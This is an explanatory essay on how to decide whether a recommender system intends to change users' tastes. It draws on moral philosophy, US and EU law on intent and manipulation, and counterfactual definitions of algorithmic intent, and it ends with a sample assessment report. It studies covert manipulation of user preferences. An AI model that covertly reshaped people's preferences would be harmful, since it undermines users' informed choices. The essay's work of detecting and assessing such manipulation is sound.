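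Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally. Someone might invite a wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy their company, but only because the friend will insist on paying. Even if a free meal is not the purpose, the invitation still seems to take advantage of the friend. *Rethinking the Party Case* (2019) argues that whether we may make use of other people depends on their independent rights. On either view, showing that a recommender did not aim to change tastes would not show that the change was acceptable.

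Kamm also relies on three signs of intention that she takes from Bratman. People who intend a result look for ways to achieve it, try another way if one fails, and avoid intentions that conflict with it. We could test for the second sign by making the series stop changing tastes and seeing whether the recommender switches to item *c*, which still changes them.

Switching would be good evidence that the recommender aims at Shift, but not switching would be weaker evidence that it does not. Liao describes a guest who passes a tray of nuts to an enemy, knowing the enemy is fatally allergic, but who would not try anything else if the enemy declined. The guest clearly intends to kill the enemy. A recommender might similarly aim at Shift only when Shift is easy to produce.

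The assessor must say which decision the conclusion is about. Núñez repeats a case that John Broome adapted from Kamm, in which a doctor gives a patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it will also kill her. The doctor also intends to admit a new patient, which requires a free bed. That plan depends on the first patient's death, but the doctor need not intend the death, because it will happen anyway. Similarly, a recommender might show the series only for Match, then promote a new genre to users whose tastes have changed. Blocking Shift would change the later promotion but not the choice of the series, so the changed promotion would not be evidence about why the recommender showed the series.

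### How the law treats mixed motives

US employment law uses both a but-for standard and a weaker one. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, workers can prove a violation by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors motivated it too. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it avoids paying damages or reinstating the worker. A court can still declare that the employer broke the law and award legal fees.

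The Supreme Court required but-for causation for age discrimination claims in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) and for Title VII retaliation claims in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

Suppose an employer dismisses someone for being old and for being late, and either reason would have been enough. The age claim fails, because the employer would have dismissed the worker for lateness anyway. If the first reason had been the worker's sex, the worker could still win under Title VII, but with limited remedies, because Title VII separates whether a motive contributed to the decision from whether removing it would have changed the decision. An assessor can separate the same two questions for Shift, although these laws are about employers' decisions and not about what recommenders intend.

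Courts have also disagreed about whether conditional intent is enough for a crime. Ashton discusses a carjacker who argued that he lacked the required intent because he threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1999, but other courts have found conditional intent insufficient for some crimes. The same question arises for a policy that would rely on Shift only if Match failed. Ashton suggests that an algorithm deployed with a fixed policy is arguably committed to what it would do in such conditions.

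Some laws do not require intent. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the Act's recitals, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines likewise do not limit the ban to manipulation that a person planned.

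Under this rule, a recommender could therefore be condemned even if Shift was a side effect, provided that tastes changed and the other conditions also held. Carroll and colleagues note a similar difference in financial law, where market manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK.

Where intent does matter, a foreseen side effect may still count as obliquely intended. English courts ask whether the result was virtually certain and whether the defendant knew this. In the noisy version, the series has an 80% chance of changing any one user's tastes, well short of virtual certainty. But if it goes to ten users, the chance that it changes at least one user's tastes is above 99.9999%. The answer could depend on whether a court considers one user or the whole audience.

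Ashton points out that oblique intent should be easier to prove than direct intent, because a court does not have to identify what the algorithm was aiming at. For a recommender with redundant routes, that is the hardest part of the inquiry. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* also offers definitions that do not require the agent's utility function.

### Requirements for a definition that suits algorithms

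Ashton lists ten prerequisites for an algorithm to have intent in the legal sense. They include an observable world, actions that can change it, a causal model that the algorithm uses to predict results, and a separate model that outsiders accept as accurate. The algorithm also needs aims and plans, though a plan can be as simple as a rule for acting in different conditions.

Ashton then gives twelve requirements for the definition itself. Several of them bear directly on the recommender:

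- The agent must have had a choice and must have foreseen that its action could cause the result.
- The result need not be likely, and the agent need not succeed.
- The agent's own view of causes and probabilities counts, even if it is wrong.
- An assessor must judge the agent's intent at the time it acted.
- If an agent intends a final result, it also intends any intermediate results that are necessary for it.

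The last requirement does not settle redundant cases. When either Match or Shift is enough for a return visit, neither is necessary, so the requirement does not imply that the recommender intends either. Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this requirement. It also covers redundant means, because it depends on what would happen if an effect were guaranteed.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent has the opposite problem. It requires a choice, knowledge, foreseeable causation and an aim, but an agent can satisfy the aim condition merely by rejecting an alternative that it expected to be less likely to produce the result. The neutral item is less likely than the series to change tastes, so even a Match-seeker that foresaw the change would count as directly intending Shift.

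Ashton defends this condition by arguing that courts infer aims in the same way. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, we conclude they meant to harm that person. This inference is reasonable when the action has no other obvious purpose. But the series has another purpose, and if rejecting the neutral item were proof of an aim, most foreseen side effects would count as intended.

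### Acting "as if" pursuing an incentive

Carroll and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence on a person. Influence is intentional if the system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to exert it, and covert if the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. The definition does not require harm, partly because people disagree about which changes are harmful.

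The words "as if" cover systems that never had an incentive. Carroll and colleagues imagine an untrained network whose random starting values happen to make it systematically and covertly change people's beliefs. No objective rewarded this behaviour, but they think it should still count as manipulation. They would say the same of a lookup table that influenced people across many situations. A table that influenced one person in one situation and otherwise acted at random probably would not count.

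Any behaviour fits some objective, because we can always define one that gives 1 for what the system did and 0 for everything else. Carroll and colleagues suggest considering only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. That would exclude contrived objectives, but it would not settle which objective explains the recommender's behaviour in training. "Suit users' tastes" and "change users' tastes" are both short, and a recommender pursuing either would always choose the series. All five policies therefore act as if they were pursuing Shift until an experimenter separates the effects.

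Judging whether a policy changed users' preferences covertly also requires evidence about the users, as does judging whether they welcome the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) consider the second question essential in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A viewer might enjoy crime drama but wish they didn't, or might want to learn to like opera. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about what people want their preferences to be. They suggest asking users before showing content that would change their preferences, but warn that a recommender might then try to change what people want to prefer.

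### Whether to use mental vocabulary

Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against saying that AI systems "believe", "know" or "intend", because such words encourage us to think of the systems as human. They reply that researchers can use familiar words precisely if they define them with a behavioural test. Saying that a policy intends Shift then means that it would act differently if Shift, perhaps together with other effects, were guaranteed. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that their use of "intent" implies nothing about a system's mind or moral status, and does not excuse its designers.

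The law offers some support for this approach. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report of someone's inner mental state. Courts routinely infer it from conduct or attribute it for purposes such as assigning blame and managing risk.

The reply answers the objection that "intends" must refer to a mind, but readers may still take the word to mean more than the test established. A system can also meet the behavioural definition of intent very easily, and Ward and colleagues say the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. An assessor can reduce both problems by reporting what the policy did in each test next to any statement about what it intends.

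### A sample report

Suppose an assessor tests a frozen recommender in a simulator of the noisy version, with a penalty of 0.1. The recommender chooses between the series and the neutral item, and every intervention is visible in the user's profile. The assessor runs 100 trials in each condition.

| Condition | Times the recommender chose the series |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 |
| Shift blocked | 99 |
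| Match blocked | 98 |
| Both blocked | 3 |
| Shift guaranteed for every user | 4 |
| Match guaranteed for every user | 2 |
| Profile altered in an unrelated way | 99 |

In further trials, the recommender can choose between the series and *b*. It switches to *b* once the series costs more than about 0.08 extra. When Match almost never fails, it switches at an extra charge of 0.01, the smallest one tested. A probe finds that the network predicts both effects before choosing, and erasing these predictions has the same results as blocking the effects. The assessor might write:

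> The recommender shows the series to bring users back, which the series can do by changing their tastes or by suiting the tastes they already have. Either effect is enough. The recommender chose the series 99 times out of 100 when the series could not change tastes, 98 times when it could not suit existing tastes, and only 3 times when it could do neither. We found no sign that the recommender values changed tastes for their own sake. It stopped showing the series when users' tastes were going to change anyway, and when users were going to get something they already liked. Compared with a documentary that suits the same users, it accepts a small extra penalty for showing the series, to guard against a poor match. At 95% confidence, the true rates are within about six percentage points of those in the table. The rates apply to this version of the recommender, these items and these simulated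 users. We did not test how often the recommender changes real users' tastes, whether they would welcome the change, or what its designers intended.

The wording of the conclusion depends on which tests the assessor ran. With only the blocks, the assessor could still conclude that changing tastes was sufficient and not necessary, but could not tell whether the recommender valued the change for its own sake. With only the first two rows, the assessor could conclude only that the recommender keeps showing the series when it cannot change tastes, which is also true of a Match-seeker and of a recommender acting from habit.
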